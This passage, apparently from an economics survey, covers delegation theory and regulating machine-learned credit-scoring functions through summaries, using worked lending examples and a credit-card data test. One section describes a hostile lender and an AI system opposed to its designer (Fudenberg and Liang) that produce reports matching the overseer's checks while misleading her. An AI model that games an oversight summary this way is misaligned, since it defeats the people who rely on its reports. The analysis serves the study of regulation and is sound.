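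In their example with ten useful options, permitting exactly those ten earns about 0.65, while no threshold earns more than about 0.19. With more options, a threshold's share of the payoff from permitting exactly the useful ones falls towards zero. But the example needs extreme numbers. One of the ten options is worth a billion when it succeeds, and even then the agent prefers it to the outside option only once in a billion cases. Khodabakhsh and colleagues proved that thresholds can do very badly only when some possible values are enormous compared with the optimal payoff. The algorithm of Bowers and colleagues also works with random outside options, so an irregular list can be worth using here.

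Correlation between values also weakens the guarantee. The share that a threshold secures then shrinks as the logarithm of 1/p grows, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of values. Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that if the agent's bias can also vary freely with the state, it is NP-hard to find a permitted set that guarantees much more than the payoff from the best single action.

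### Paying to check

The principal may be able to inspect proposals, but only at a cost. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) let her inspect options herself, delegate for a fixed fee, or combine the two. An agent who expects no inspection may misreport a project's value. As in the case without verification, no rule guarantees a fixed share of the first best, so they compare simple rules with the best possible mechanism.

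Searching alone and a simple form of delegation can each earn an arbitrarily small share of what the best mechanism earns. If delegation is free, however, the principal can calculate whether she does better by searching alone or by delegating and making a single inspection. The better of these two plans always earns at least a third of the optimum, and at least half if all inspections cost the same.

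### Choosing several projects at once

A manager may also propose a combination of projects. Suppose head office can fund any two of three. Two are safe and worth 1 each, while the third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The manager prefers the safe projects. If head office accepts any two, the manager proposes both safe ones and head office earns 2. If it reserves one of the two places for the risky project, the manager proposes one safe project and adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12. Head office then earns 4 on average, compared with a first best of 4.75.

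This example comes from Abdi and colleagues, who proved that reserving places and setting a threshold for each group guarantees half the first best whenever the feasible combinations form a matroid. The previous guarantee was a quarter. A matroid is a system in which any smaller feasible combination can be extended with a project from any larger one. A limit on the number of projects is a simple example.

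A spending limit does not usually form a matroid, because one expensive project can crowd out several cheap ones. But removing a project from a feasible combination still leaves a feasible one. Under this condition alone, a gambler who sees the projects one at a time cannot secure any fixed share of the first best, but delegation can. The agent sees every project before proposing and has no reason to leave out one that would still be acceptable.

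Banihashem and colleagues proved a guarantee of 11% for this case in 2025. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 41.4% and showed that no rule can guarantee more than 48.1%. To reach 41.4%, head office has to pick the right rule from a large family by computing expected payoffs, and Abdi and colleagues make no claim about how long that would take. A single threshold on the proposal's total value guarantees 30%. Given the 48.1% limit, using this simple rule lowers head office's guaranteed share by at most about 18 percentage points.

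## Simple learned functions compared with complex ones the principal sees in summary

A bank with hundreds of thousands of loan applicants uses machine learning, in which a computer fits a function to past cases, to score every applicant. The bank does not submit each decision to its regulator, so the regulator can only restrict the function. In the model of Blattner and colleagues, the agent chooses this function as its action, rather than a single budget or project.

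The regulator in the model can take in only a few numbers. She can require the bank to use a function simple enough for those numbers to describe completely, or she can allow any function and use the numbers to control a summary of it. The simple function gives the bank no room to pursue its own aims, but it doesn't use some useful information. If she allows a complex function, that information is used, but the bank decides how to use whatever the summary leaves out.

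### A lender, a regulator and four kinds of applicant

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from two facts: whether the applicant has defaulted before, and whether the applicant has a home-equity line of credit, which is a loan facility secured on a house. Half of all applicants have a past default and 30% have a credit line, and the two facts are independent. Write x₁ = 1 for a past default and x₂ = 1 for a credit line. The lender would like to use the score

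f(x₁, x₂) = 0.6 − 0.2(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.3(x₂ − 0.3) + 0.2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.3).

Because the last term is an interaction, a credit line raises the score by 40 points out of 100 for applicants with a past default and by 20 for the rest.

The regulator worries more about recessions, when a credit line is a weaker sign that somebody will repay. She agrees with the lender about everything except the coefficient on the credit line, which she would set at 0.2 instead of 0.3. Blattner and colleagues use "model shift" for this kind of disagreement, in which the two parties care about the same applicants but want different predictions for them.

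The summary is a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. Here the regulator can see only a constant and the effect of past default, which tells her the average score of applicants with a past default and of those without one. If she instead insists on a fully visible function, the lender can use only past default.

| Applicant | Share | Lender's score | Regulator's ideal | Score from past default only |
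|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 35% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| No default, credit line | 15% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Past default, no credit line | 35% | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Past default, credit line | 15% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Regulator's loss | | 0.0021 | 0 | 0.0105 |

The regulator's loss is the average squared difference between the score and her ideal score. The lender overrates credit lines, but its function gives her one-fifth of the loss she gets from the small function, which ignores them.

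### Who controls which part of the function

The general result rests on a way of splitting functions in two. Any function f equals ℓ + r, where ℓ is its regression on the visible variables and r is the remainder. Regression makes r uncorrelated with everything in ℓ. If the agent's ideal function is ℓ_A + r_A, the agent's average squared error is therefore

E[(f − f_A)²] = E[(ℓ − ℓ_A)²] + E[(r − r_A)²],

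with no term that mixes the two parts.

The principal fixes ℓ, since the summary shows her exactly that part. The agent can then affect only the second term, and makes it zero by choosing r = r_A, whatever ℓ the principal demanded. She knows this when she sets the rule. Her own loss splits in the same way, so under model shift she demands ℓ_P, the visible part of her ideal function. The result is ℓ_P + r_A, so the principal decides the summarized part and the agent decides the rest (Proposition 1 in the paper).

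In the example, the two parties already agree on the visible part, so the regulator's demand changes nothing. But suppose the lender also wants to add five points to every score in order to lend more. If the regulator does nothing, this raises her loss from 0.0021 to 0.0046. If she requires average scores of 0.70 and 0.50 in the two groups, the extra five points disappear and her loss returns to 0.0021.

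The regulator can remove a lender's constant bias more easily than head office could remove the branch manager's, because it knows how often applicants repay on average, while head office did not know how much the branch could usefully spend. A scoring function also makes many decisions at once, so a rule that fixes the average score works like the fixed total that head office set for several branches. The lender can raise one applicant's score only by lowering another's.

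The proof uses squared loss to keep the two parts separate. If the agent's errors in ℓ changed the loss from errors in r, the agent would adjust the hidden part in response to the principal's demand. The proof also requires that the agent can change the visible part freely without changing the rest, which holds if the function class contains all linear functions of the visible variables and all weighted sums of its members.

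The other main assumption is that the principal knows the joint distribution of the variables and the outcome, which she needs to calculate ℓ_P and predict r_A. This assumption removes the agent's private information, which was the reason to delegate in Holmström's model. The agent still has a role because the principal cannot handle a function as detailed as the agent's. Blattner and colleagues make the assumption to separate the effect of complexity from that of private information.

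### When the principal should allow complexity

Under model shift, allowing any function and fixing its summary leaves the principal with a loss of E[(r_A − r_P)²]. This is the part of the disagreement that the summary cannot express. If she allows only functions of the visible variables, she can dictate ℓ_P but loses the whole of r_P, for a loss of E[r_P²]. Complex functions are better for her exactly when

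E[(r_A − r_P)²] < E[r_P²].

The core inequality in Theorem 1 requires the disagreement between principal and agent to be easier to summarize than the principal's own ideal function. The theorem also covers the case where the small function and the summary use different variables. Each side of the inequality is then the error left by the best regression on the relevant variables.

With the same variables on both sides, multiplying out the squares gives a more convenient test:

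E[r_A r_P] > ½ E[r_A²].

The principal gains from letting the agent use hidden information only if a regression of the principal's ideal hidden part on the agent's has a slope above one half. So the agent can exaggerate the importance of hidden information by almost a factor of two before the principal would do better banning its use.

In the lending example, let t be the coefficient that the regulator wants on the credit line. The variance of x₂ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the variance of the interaction is 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0525. If she allows any function and fixes the two averages, her loss is

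0.21(0.3 − t)².

If she allows only past default, she loses both the effect of the credit line and the interaction, which she and the lender agree on:

0.21t² + 0.0525 × 0.2² = 0.21t² + 0.0021.

The t² terms cancel in the comparison. The complex function is better if 0.0189 − 0.126t < 0.0021, which means t > 0.0168/0.126, or about 0.133.

| Regulator's coefficient on a credit line | Any function, summary fixed | Past default only |
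|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (full agreement) | 0 | 0.0210 |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 0.0105 |
| 0.133 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 0.0084 | 0.0042 |
| 0 | 0.0189 | 0.0021 |
| −0.1 | 0.0336 | 0.0042 |

Without the interaction, the threshold would be 0.15, half of the lender's coefficient. The shared interaction lowers the threshold a little because a small function also omits the interaction. With an interaction of 0.6, complexity would be worth allowing for any positive t. The share of applicants with credit lines does not affect the threshold because it scales both losses equally.

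Blattner and colleagues also consider a regulator who sees a credit line as a bad sign because she cares only about outcomes in a downturn. At t = −0.1, she would let the lender use credit lines only if the interaction exceeded about 0.77. The size of a disagreement therefore matters less than whether the agent's use of the hidden information moves predictions in a direction the principal also wants.

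The lender always prefers the complex function, because a small one leaves the lender worse off by E[r_A²], or 0.0210 in the example, whatever averages the regulator requires. When the regulator also does better with the complex function, a rule that allows only small functions harms both.

A summary can be sufficient without being accurate. When the regulator and the lender fully agree, the averages by past default account for only about a third of the variance in the lender's scores, yet the regulator loses nothing. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that a regulator cannot have unrestricted models, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation errors all at once. Theorem 1 suggests that giving up accuracy in the explanation may do little harm, as long as the errors concern matters on which the parties agree. *The Limits of AI Explainability* proposes setting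 separate requirements for each purpose and limiting error only in the cases relevant to that purpose.

Because the test uses average loss, it can favour an agent who is quite far from the principal's ideal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every problem to an AI system requires nearly perfect alignment when its values differ from the principal's and both face the same distribution of problems. With moderate misalignment, it can be rational to delegate particular types of problem, or to accept worse decisions in some cases for a better average. In the table of applicants, the regulator accepts scores seven points too high for everyone with a credit line because the alternative is worse overall. A principal who cannot tolerate a seven-point error for any group would need a different test.

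### Preferences about differences between groups

A principal may also object to a function because it gives one group lower scores than another. Blattner and colleagues show that a simple form of this objection is a case of model shift. In their example, a company's manager scores job applicants. The manager cares only about accuracy, while the company subtracts λ times the gap between men's and women's average scores from its payoff.

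Let g(x) be the share of men among applicants with characteristics x, and let ḡ be their overall share. The gap in average scores equals

E[f(x)(g(x) − ḡ)] / [ḡ(1 − ḡ)].

This is linear in f, so adding it to a squared error only moves the point at which the total is lowest. The company acts as if its ideal score were

f_P(x) = f_A(x) − λ(g(x) − ḡ) / [2ḡ(1 − ḡ)].

It wants to raise the scores of applicants whose characteristics are more common among women, and lower other applicants' scores. Neither party needs to use an applicant's sex in the function.

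Suppose half the applicants are men, and the two facts about each applicant are whether they have a college degree and whether their résumé has a gap. Thirty percent of applicants have a gap. Men make up 65% of applicants without a gap but only 15% of those with one, regardless of education. If the manager's function deducts 0.3 for a gap, men score 12.6 points higher than women on average. The company's ideal deduction is 0.3 − λ.

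If the company can see only how the function treats degrees, and the interaction is again 0.2, the arithmetic is the same as for the lender. The company does better with a complex function as long as its ideal deduction is more than 0.133, which requires λ below about 0.167. A company that dislikes the gap more than this would rather the manager ignored résumé gaps altogether.

The linear penalty keeps falling after the gap reaches zero, so at any λ above 0.3 this company would want women to score higher than men on average. In the August 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues instead penalize the square of the gap. That penalty never rewards reversing the gap, but the company's ideal then no longer differs from the manager's by a fixed amount for each type of applicant.

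### When the parties care about different cases

Under covariate shift, principal and agent want the same prediction for any given case but give the cases different weights. For example, a vendor may build a screening tool to work well on its sample of patients, while the hospital that buys the tool cares about its own patients.

Theorem 1 also covers this case. An agent who may use any function predicts every case as well as possible, so the weights do not affect the choice. The principal wants the same predictions, so she gets her first best with or without a summary. A limit on complexity can create a disagreement between them, because an agent who must use a small function has to accept errors somewhere and will put them where they matter least to the agent.

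Suppose a patient's risk of a disease is 10%, plus 10 percentage points for high blood pressure and 30 points for a heart condition. In the vendor's sample, 30% of patients have a heart condition, regardless of blood pressure. At the hospital, half the patients have high blood pressure, and 60% of them have a heart condition, compared with 10% of those with normal blood pressure.

If the tool may use only blood pressure, the best predictions for the vendor are 19% and 29%, while the best for the hospital are 13% and 38%. The vendor's predictions cause the hospital a loss of 0.0207. If the hospital dictated both predictions, it would still lose 0.0149 because the tool ignores heart conditions. An unrestricted tool causes no loss.

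This result holds only if the agent's sample includes every kind of case the principal cares about. If the hospital treats children and the vendor's sample contains only adults, the vendor has no reason to predict children's risk correctly. The agent also needs enough data, because a function fitted to a limited sample has to trade errors in some cases for errors in others. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that the weights then matter again.

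The two kinds of shift can occur together. Suppose the regulator wants a coefficient of 0.2 on credit lines and weights the cases as if half of all applicants had a credit line, instead of 30%. Proposition 1 still holds, but she no longer demands the visible part of her own ideal function. Under her weights, the lender's hidden exaggeration now raises the average score by two points, so she asks for averages two points lower. With this correction, her loss is 0.0025.

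### An agent who uses the hidden part against the principal

In Proposition 1, the agent fills in the part of the function that the summary leaves out with the predictions that are most accurate by its own standards. A hostile agent could match the same summary and do far more damage.

Suppose the regulator demands average scores of 0.70 and 0.50 and requires all scores to lie between 0 and 1. A hostile lender could give 0 to every applicant with a credit line, 1 to every applicant with neither a credit line nor a default, and about 0.71 to the rest. These scores meet both averages, but the regulator's loss is 0.235, compared with 0.0021 for the ordinary lender and 0.0105 for the small function. Given these losses, she should insist on the small function if the chance that the lender is hostile exceeds about 3.6%.

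The case for complexity therefore depends on the agent disagreeing with the principal only to a limited extent. The summary provides little evidence of that, because an ordinary lender and a hostile one can produce the same summary.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyze an agent of this kind. A designer asks an AI system which patients need a treatment. The system may share the designer's aims or be completely opposed to them, but its report has to match the success rates the designer already knows for each group of patients. These rates restrict the report much as the required averages restrict the lender.

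In the paper's example, a treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it has a payoff of 1, and treating one who does not has a payoff of −1. The designer gives the system an unfamiliar characteristic that 40% of patients have. In both the best and worst cases, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the system reports this correctly and the designer gets 0.4. In the worst case, it reports that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the other patients do. This report matches the known overall rate of 40%, and the designer acts on it by treating the other 60%, none of whom need treatment, for a payoff of −0.6. Without the system, the designer would treat nobody and get zero.

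The designer in this model limits the damage by restricting which inputs the system may use. If 25% of patients need treatment and the only new characteristic separates 1% of patients from the rest, a hostile system can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. A friendly system also helps at most 1%. Fudenberg and Liang thus give a reason for restricting the agent's inputs that is absent from Theorem 1, where the principal knows what the agent wants.

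### Data that only the agent has

The August 2021 version of the model is closer to Holmström's. The agent learns the right predictions from training data that the principal has not seen when she writes the rules, and she does not know how biased the agent is. But she can check the summary against the training data in a later audit.

Restricting the function class now has another disadvantage, because the principal has to fix part of the function before anybody knows what it should be. Suppose her ideal coefficient on credit lines has mean 0.2 and standard deviation σ, and the lender always adds 0.1 to it. Her expected loss is 0.21 × 0.1² = 0.0021 if she leaves the coefficient to the lender and 0.21σ² if she fixes it at 0.2 in advance, so she should fix it only if σ is below 0.1.

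Blattner and colleagues prove this for functions with any number of parts. If the principal's uncertainty about her ideal exceeds the disagreement in every direction, she does better to impose no restriction than to require a fully visible function. Head office made the same comparison when it weighed the variance of useful spending, 1/12, against the manager's squared bias. In the later version, the condition is instead that complex functions perform sufficiently better than simple ones and that the disagreement is limited.

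If the principal does not know the right summary even at the audit, she should not demand exact values. Suppose she cares only about the lender's average score, her ideal average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and the lender wants an average 0.05 higher than her ideal. Under squared loss, the loss from the hidden part of the function is still separate, so the average can be treated as a single action, as in Holmström's model. The best rule caps the average at 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.0019 from this part of the function. Fixing the average at 0.65 would give a loss of 0.0075. If the summary contains several numbers, the permitted sets become more complicated, like those Kleiner found for several decisions.

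The principal can also be misled by a summary calculated on unrepresentative cases. If half the applicants in the regulator's test sample have credit lines, instead of 30%, the lender's function produces average scores of 0.74 and 0.58. She would conclude that the lender inflates scores by four and eight points, although both of its true averages are what she wants. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that an auditor who can only submit queries, and does not know the platform's distribution of cases, gets a biased estimate of the platform's model. It proposes an audit in which the platform cooperates while protecting the privacy of its data.

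Waiting for actual defaults would give the principal more information, but high defaults may come from a recession or from a bad function. In the 2021 model, the agent's penalty for failing an audit is infinite, and any outcome can occur under any function. The principal therefore cannot base the audit on outcomes, because no lender would accept even a small risk of failure. Finite fines would make outcomes useful. They would also push cautious lenders to turn down good but risky applicants, so the principal would still have a reason to check the summary before the lender uses the function.

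### When errors are not squared

Squared loss gives the lender a reason to score every applicant accurately, but a lender that cares only about approvals has no such reason. Suppose such a lender wants to approve as many people as possible and approves everyone with a score of at least 0.6. The regulator again demands averages of 0.70 and 0.50.

The lender can give a score of 0.70 to every applicant without a past default. Among applicants with a past default, it can give 0.62 to the 70% who have no credit line and 0.22 to the 30% who have one, which averages 0.50. It then approves 85% of applicants, while 65% would be approved under the regulator's ideal scores. Among applicants with a past default, it turns down the safer ones and accepts the riskier ones. Half of all its decisions are wrong by the regulator's standard, compared with 15% for a function that uses only past default.

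Blattner and colleagues expect similar results when the model applies directly to yes-or-no decisions, which is plausible if the summary also describes those decisions. If the regulator requires the lender to approve everyone without a past default and 30% of those with one, the lender can no longer gain approvals by rearranging scores. As long as it has some interest in being repaid, it will choose applicants with credit lines for the 30%, as the regulator would.

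Less drastic changes in the loss may matter little. In an early test on credit-card data, Blattner and colleagues used log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. The two parts of the function no longer separate neatly under this loss, so they had to find the lender's best response by computer search. Complex functions with a suitable summary still did better than simple ones.

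### Using both restrictions together

The principal can combine a restriction on the function with a summary. In the lending example, she could fix the two averages and also require that credit lines have no effect on scores on average, while letting their effect differ between applicants with and without a past default. This keeps the interaction that both parties want, so her loss is 0.21t², always 0.0021 less than with the small function. If her ideal coefficient t is 0.1, her loss is 0.0021 with the combined rule, 0.0042 with the small function and 0.0084 with the summary alone. If t is above 0.15, she does better with the summary alone.

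It is less clear how she would enforce such a rule on a part of the function she cannot see. If she could enforce any restriction and knew the distribution, she could dictate her ideal function. Blattner and colleagues accept that combining the two policies can improve the outcome but suspect that doing so may be unrealistic.

In the 2021 version, a principal with a well-chosen summary needs no restriction on the function class if her uncertainty about her own ideal is, in every direction, at least as large as the biggest disagreement the summary misses. A good summary makes this condition easier to meet because it deals with the largest disagreements first.

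Another proposition in that version is too strong. It claims that a restriction and a summary together achieve the first best if the varying part of the disagreement has no more dimensions than the summary, however many constant biases remain. But no restriction written in advance can remove a constant bias from a decision whose right answer varies. In the branch example, the best permitted set still left a loss of 0.0087. The claim holds if the principal's ideal is constant wherever the summary misses a constant bias.

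### Who decides what the principal can see

The model takes the limits of the summary as given, but in practice the agent often influences them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat companies and agencies that use algorithms as agents of the public, and argue that these agents can use secrecy to hide self-serving choices. Such agents usually say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system, claims that Cofone and Strandburg would not accept without scrutiny. They propose that large differences in error rates between groups, or a lopsided pattern of errors, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agent could rebut. Error rates are themselves a summary, and publishing them reveals little about how the function works.

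In the opposite case, the agent chooses the summary in the principal's interest. Fudenberg and Liang describe 2024 work by Yang and colleagues in which an AI system shares the principal's aims and gives her a simpler account of a model she may be unable to understand. The system chooses the account that improves her worst-case payoff across all models consistent with that account. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies the more general question of which regulatory mechanisms are possible when the regulator knows less than the company.

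In the lending example, the lender has a clear motive for secrecy. If the regulator sees only past default and wants a coefficient of 0.2 on credit lines, the lender gets the function it wants. If she could also see the effect of credit lines, she would correct the function, and the lender would lose 0.0021. The lender would lose ten times as much under a rule that allowed only past default, so it would rather disclose than face that rule. But the regulator has to commit to the rule in advance, because if the lender refuses to disclose, she loses less by accepting its function (0.0021) than by enforcing the rule (0.0105).

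## Choosing the summary, and a test on credit-card data

In the lending example, the regulator could see only how scores varied with past defaults. If she can choose which variables the summary covers, she can often do much better without taking in more numbers.

### Summarizing the disagreement

Blattner and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the regulator should use a targeted summary, which contains the variables that best predict the difference between the lender's ideal score and her own. They note that many standard tools for explaining machine-learned functions are designed to produce what they call an agnostic summary, which describes as much of the lender's function as possible.

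The proof is short. Under model shift, the regulator loses only the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. If the summary covers a set S of variables, that loss is

min over β of E[(f_A − f_P − x_S′β)²],

where x_S′β is a weighted sum of the variables in S. Among the sets small enough for her to take in, she should pick the one with the smallest loss. An agnostic summary minimizes E[(f_A − x_S′β)²] instead, which does not depend on what she wants.

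In the original lending example, both methods would pick credit lines, which account for 61% of the variance in the lender's scores and for all of the disagreement. To make the methods choose differently, suppose both parties agree that a past default should lower the score by 40 points instead of 20. The summary can contain a constant and one variable.

| Variable in the summary | Share of the lender's score variance | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
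|---|---|---|---|
| Past default (agnostic) | 66% | 0.0021 | 0 |
| Credit line (targeted) | 31% | 0 | 0.0021 |

The agnostic summary accounts for two thirds of the variance but shows the regulator only what she and the lender already agree on. With the targeted summary, she requires average scores of 0.74 for applicants with a credit line and 0.54 for the rest, where the lender would have chosen 0.81 and 0.51. The lender complies by reducing the effect of a credit line from 0.3 to 0.2 and leaving everything else as both parties want it.

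In both rows, the two losses add up to 0.0021. The lender has to give up the part of the disagreement that the summary shows, and the regulator has to accept the part that it misses. A summary that is better for the regulator is therefore worse for the lender.

A targeted summary also weakens the case for banning information. If the summary shows credit lines, the regulator can set their coefficient herself and doesn't need to ban their use.

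This works so well because the parties disagree about only one variable. If they disagreed equally about 50 uncorrelated variables, a five-variable summary would settle only a tenth of the disagreement. The regulator also needs some idea of where the disagreement lies. If she is unsure, Blattner and colleagues recommend the summary that leaves the least disagreement on average across the possibilities. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly evaluates explanations in general by the expected payoff of the decisions they inform.

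### Disagreements about groups

When a principal objects to a gap between two groups' average scores, its disagreement with the agent about each case depends on how common each group is among similar applicants. The best summary therefore uses the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict the outcome poorly. The strength of the principal's objection, λ, scales the whole disagreement, so it does not affect which variables are best.

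If the principal can observe group membership, the summary can be simpler still. In the hiring example with λ = 0.1, the company wants the manager to deduct 0.2 for a gap in the résumé instead of 0.3, which would cut the difference between men's and women's average scores from 12.6 points to 8.4. It can fix the overall average and require a difference of exactly 8.4 points. The most accurate way for the manager to comply is to reduce the deduction to 0.2. The company therefore gets its first best from two averages, without checking how the function treats résumés.

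Blattner and colleagues trace this rule to 2019 work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They extend it to cases where the principal sees only facts correlated with group membership, and they apply this version to real credit files.

### The credit-card data

Blattner and colleagues use data from a US credit bureau. The main sample contains about 300,000 files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, 85% of whom repaid without any default over the next two years. Each file has 518 variables, such as past defaults, balances and credit limits. They fitted the scoring functions on 80% of the files and measured their performance on the other 20%.

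The complex functions are boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The simple functions are linear regressions on five variables. Each summary also covers five variables and a constant.

There are about 305 billion ways to choose five variables out of 518, too many to compare, so the researchers used the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until five variables remained. This method is fast but does not always find the best five.

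Blattner and colleagues calculated the regulated lender's response with a formula instead of letting a lender search for ways around the rules. They took the trees that an unregulated lender would fit, removed the part that the five summary variables explain, and put the regulator's preferred coefficients in its place. According to Proposition 1, a lender with squared loss responds this way. A lender that cares only about approvals could respond very differently. In the July 2021 version, they planned to search for the most distorted neural network that each rule would allow, but the later versions use the formula.

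The test also assumes that the regulator knows a lot. She fits her own boosted trees to the same data to work out which coefficients to demand.

### A regulator who dislikes gaps between groups

In one test, the lender wants only accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. None of the functions uses group membership. The approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates when the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

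| Function | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average score gap (points) | Prediction error | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no restriction | 4.6 | 10.1 | 0.0934 | 0.125 |
| Lender's choice, agnostic summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 | 0.117 |
| Lender's choice, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 | 0.115 |
| Lender's choice, five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 | 0.130 |
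| Regulator's choice, five variables | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 | 0.125 |
| Regulator's choice, no restriction | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 | 0.111 |

The regulator's loss in the last column is the prediction error plus λ times the score gap. The two unrestricted functions determine λ. Moving from the lender's function to the regulator's raises the error by 0.0143 and narrows the score gap by 0.0921. With squared loss, the error added per unit of narrowing rises steadily from zero to λ along the way, so it averages λ/2. This makes λ twice the ratio of 0.0143 to 0.0921, or about 0.31.

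Both sides do better with the targeted summary than with the regulator's preferred simple function. The prediction error falls from 0.1142 to 0.1031, and the approval gap from 1.0 points to about zero. The average score gap rises slightly, from 3.5 points to 4.0. This adds less than 0.002 to the regulator's loss, while the better predictions reduce it by 0.011.

Without a summary, allowing complex functions would hardly help the principal, because her loss from the unrestricted lender's function is almost exactly the same as her loss from her own five-variable function. The targeted summary takes her about 66% of the way from the unrestricted lender's function to her ideal, and the agnostic one takes her 57% of the way. Most of the benefit comes from having any reasonable summary, and targeting adds a little more.

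In Blattner and colleagues' results, the lender has a lower error with the agnostic summary (0.1025) than with the targeted one (0.1031), although they write that both the regulator and the lender get their best outcomes with a targeted summary. The theory predicts the lender's result, since a summary that reveals more of the disagreement forces the lender to give up more.

The approval gap of zero is partly luck. The regulator's payoff depends on the gap in scores, not on the gap in approvals, and her ideal function would approve minority applicants 2.3 percentage points more often than majority applicants. A summary that captured more of the disagreement could therefore push the approval gap past zero, so that minority applicants were approved more often. The test set has only about 60,000 files, a fifth of them from minority applicants, so chance could move each approval gap by several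 tenths of a point, which is more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.0.

The credit files do not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers inferred them from names and addresses, which is another source of error. This method is more likely to misclassify minority members who live in mostly non-minority areas, and these people tend to have higher incomes and more education. Blattner and colleagues doubt that these errors change their conclusions qualitatively, but the exact size of each gap is less certain than it appears in the table.

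### What the two summaries look at

The agnostic summary mostly covers signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts that were ever overdue and the number that were at least 60 days late. The targeted summary includes the average credit limit on the applicant's cards and whether the applicant tends to pay off the balance in full. Blattner and colleagues suggest that these broader patterns of credit use may reflect historical exclusion from formal credit, which would explain why they predict group membership.

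The two summaries share two variables. One indicates that the balance on a recent premium card is missing from the file, and the other that the file shows no recent non-medical debt collection. The targeted summary also has a variable for a missing credit limit on a recent premium card. Its correlations with default and group membership match those of the missing-balance variable to four decimal places, so the two are probably near-duplicates. A better search might have chosen a more informative variable instead.

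Blattner and colleagues chose the agnostic variables by how well they predict repayment rather than how well they reproduce the lender's scores. The two criteria are equivalent for a lender that predicts repayment as accurately as possible, but they can differ for other lenders. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) simplified small scoring formulas on four sets of financial data and found that a simpler rule could classify cases well without faithfully reproducing the original formula. A regulator who wants to check what a lender is doing therefore needs a summary of the lender's actual function, even if another short rule predicts defaults just as well.

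### How simple the simple function has to be

If every applicant got the same score, the prediction error would be about 0.130. The unrestricted trees reduce this by 28%, the trees with a targeted summary by 21%, and the regulator's five-variable regression by 12%.

Most of the advantage of the complex functions comes from using more variables. A linear regression on all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, which is only slightly worse than 0.0934 for the trees and much better than 0.1103 for the lender's five-variable regression. The 518-variable regression is easy to calculate, but it has too many coefficients for a regulator who can take in only five numbers.

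Blattner and colleagues also predicted repayment from a single commercial credit score, with an error of 0.1031, the same as for the trees with a targeted summary. A one-input rule can therefore predict much better than their five-variable regressions if somebody has already condensed the credit file into that input. But the regulator would then have to trust or check the commercial score, whose formula may be as hard to understand as the trees. The researchers do not report what gap between groups this one-input rule would produce.

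The main result, that complex functions with a summary do better, still holds when the summary and the simple regression each use ten or twenty variables instead of five.

### A regulator who worries about a downturn

In another test, the regulator cares only about how well the scores predict repayment in a downturn, while the lender gives the downturn a weight of 20%. To simulate a downturn, Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 files of people whose recent credit-card applications had been unsuccessful. They assumed that these people would repay in normal times and default in a downturn, while everyone else would behave the same in both.

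| Function | Error in normal times | Error in a downturn | Lender's weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no restriction | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Lender's choice, agnostic summary | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Lender's choice, targeted summary | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
| Lender's choice, five variables | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Regulator's choice, five variables | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |
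| Regulator's choice, no restriction | 0.1305 | 0.1513 | 0.135 |

Again, the regulator and the lender both prefer the trees with a targeted summary to the regulator's five-variable function. The regulator's error falls from 0.1752 to 0.1555, and the lender's falls from 0.142 to 0.131.

Blattner and colleagues go further and conclude that both sides prefer complex functions with a summary to any simple function, however that function weighs their preferences. This is wrong for the lender, which would rather use its own five-variable function, with a weighted error of 0.123, than the trees with either summary. In the test on group differences, however, the lender does better with the trees and a summary than with its own simple function.

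A lender in this position might therefore support a law that requires simple functions but lets lenders choose the coefficients. Such a law would be bad for the regulator, who benefits from a simple function only if she can also dictate what it contains. In both tests, her loss is larger when the lender chooses its own five-variable function than when the lender is unrestricted.

Targeting hardly matters in the downturn test. The targeted summary reduces the regulator's error by 0.0223 and the agnostic one by 0.0214, out of a possible 0.0265. About half of the possible gain comes from correcting the average score, which any summary with a constant can do. The added applicants make up a seventh of the files, and the regulator's estimate of their default rate is 80 percentage points higher than the lender's, so she wants the average predicted default rate to be about 11 points higher. Many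 variables that predict default also predict which applicants the downturn would affect, so the agnostic summary achieves much of the remaining gain too.

A real recession might affect borrowers in ways that many variables each predict weakly, and five variables would then capture less of the disagreement. Even in this test, the effect on lending decisions is small. The unrestricted lender approves 64.8% of the applicants who would default in a downturn, and the targeted summary lowers this to 63.5%. With the regulator's five-variable function, the share would be 67.7%.

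Both tests assume that the regulator checks the function before the lender uses it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes the stage a rule targets from the stage at which the regulator checks compliance. Either can come before training, between training and use, or after use has begun. Checks after use has begun could catch some of the manipulation that these tests leave out, but too late for the first applicants.

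### When the explanation is honest

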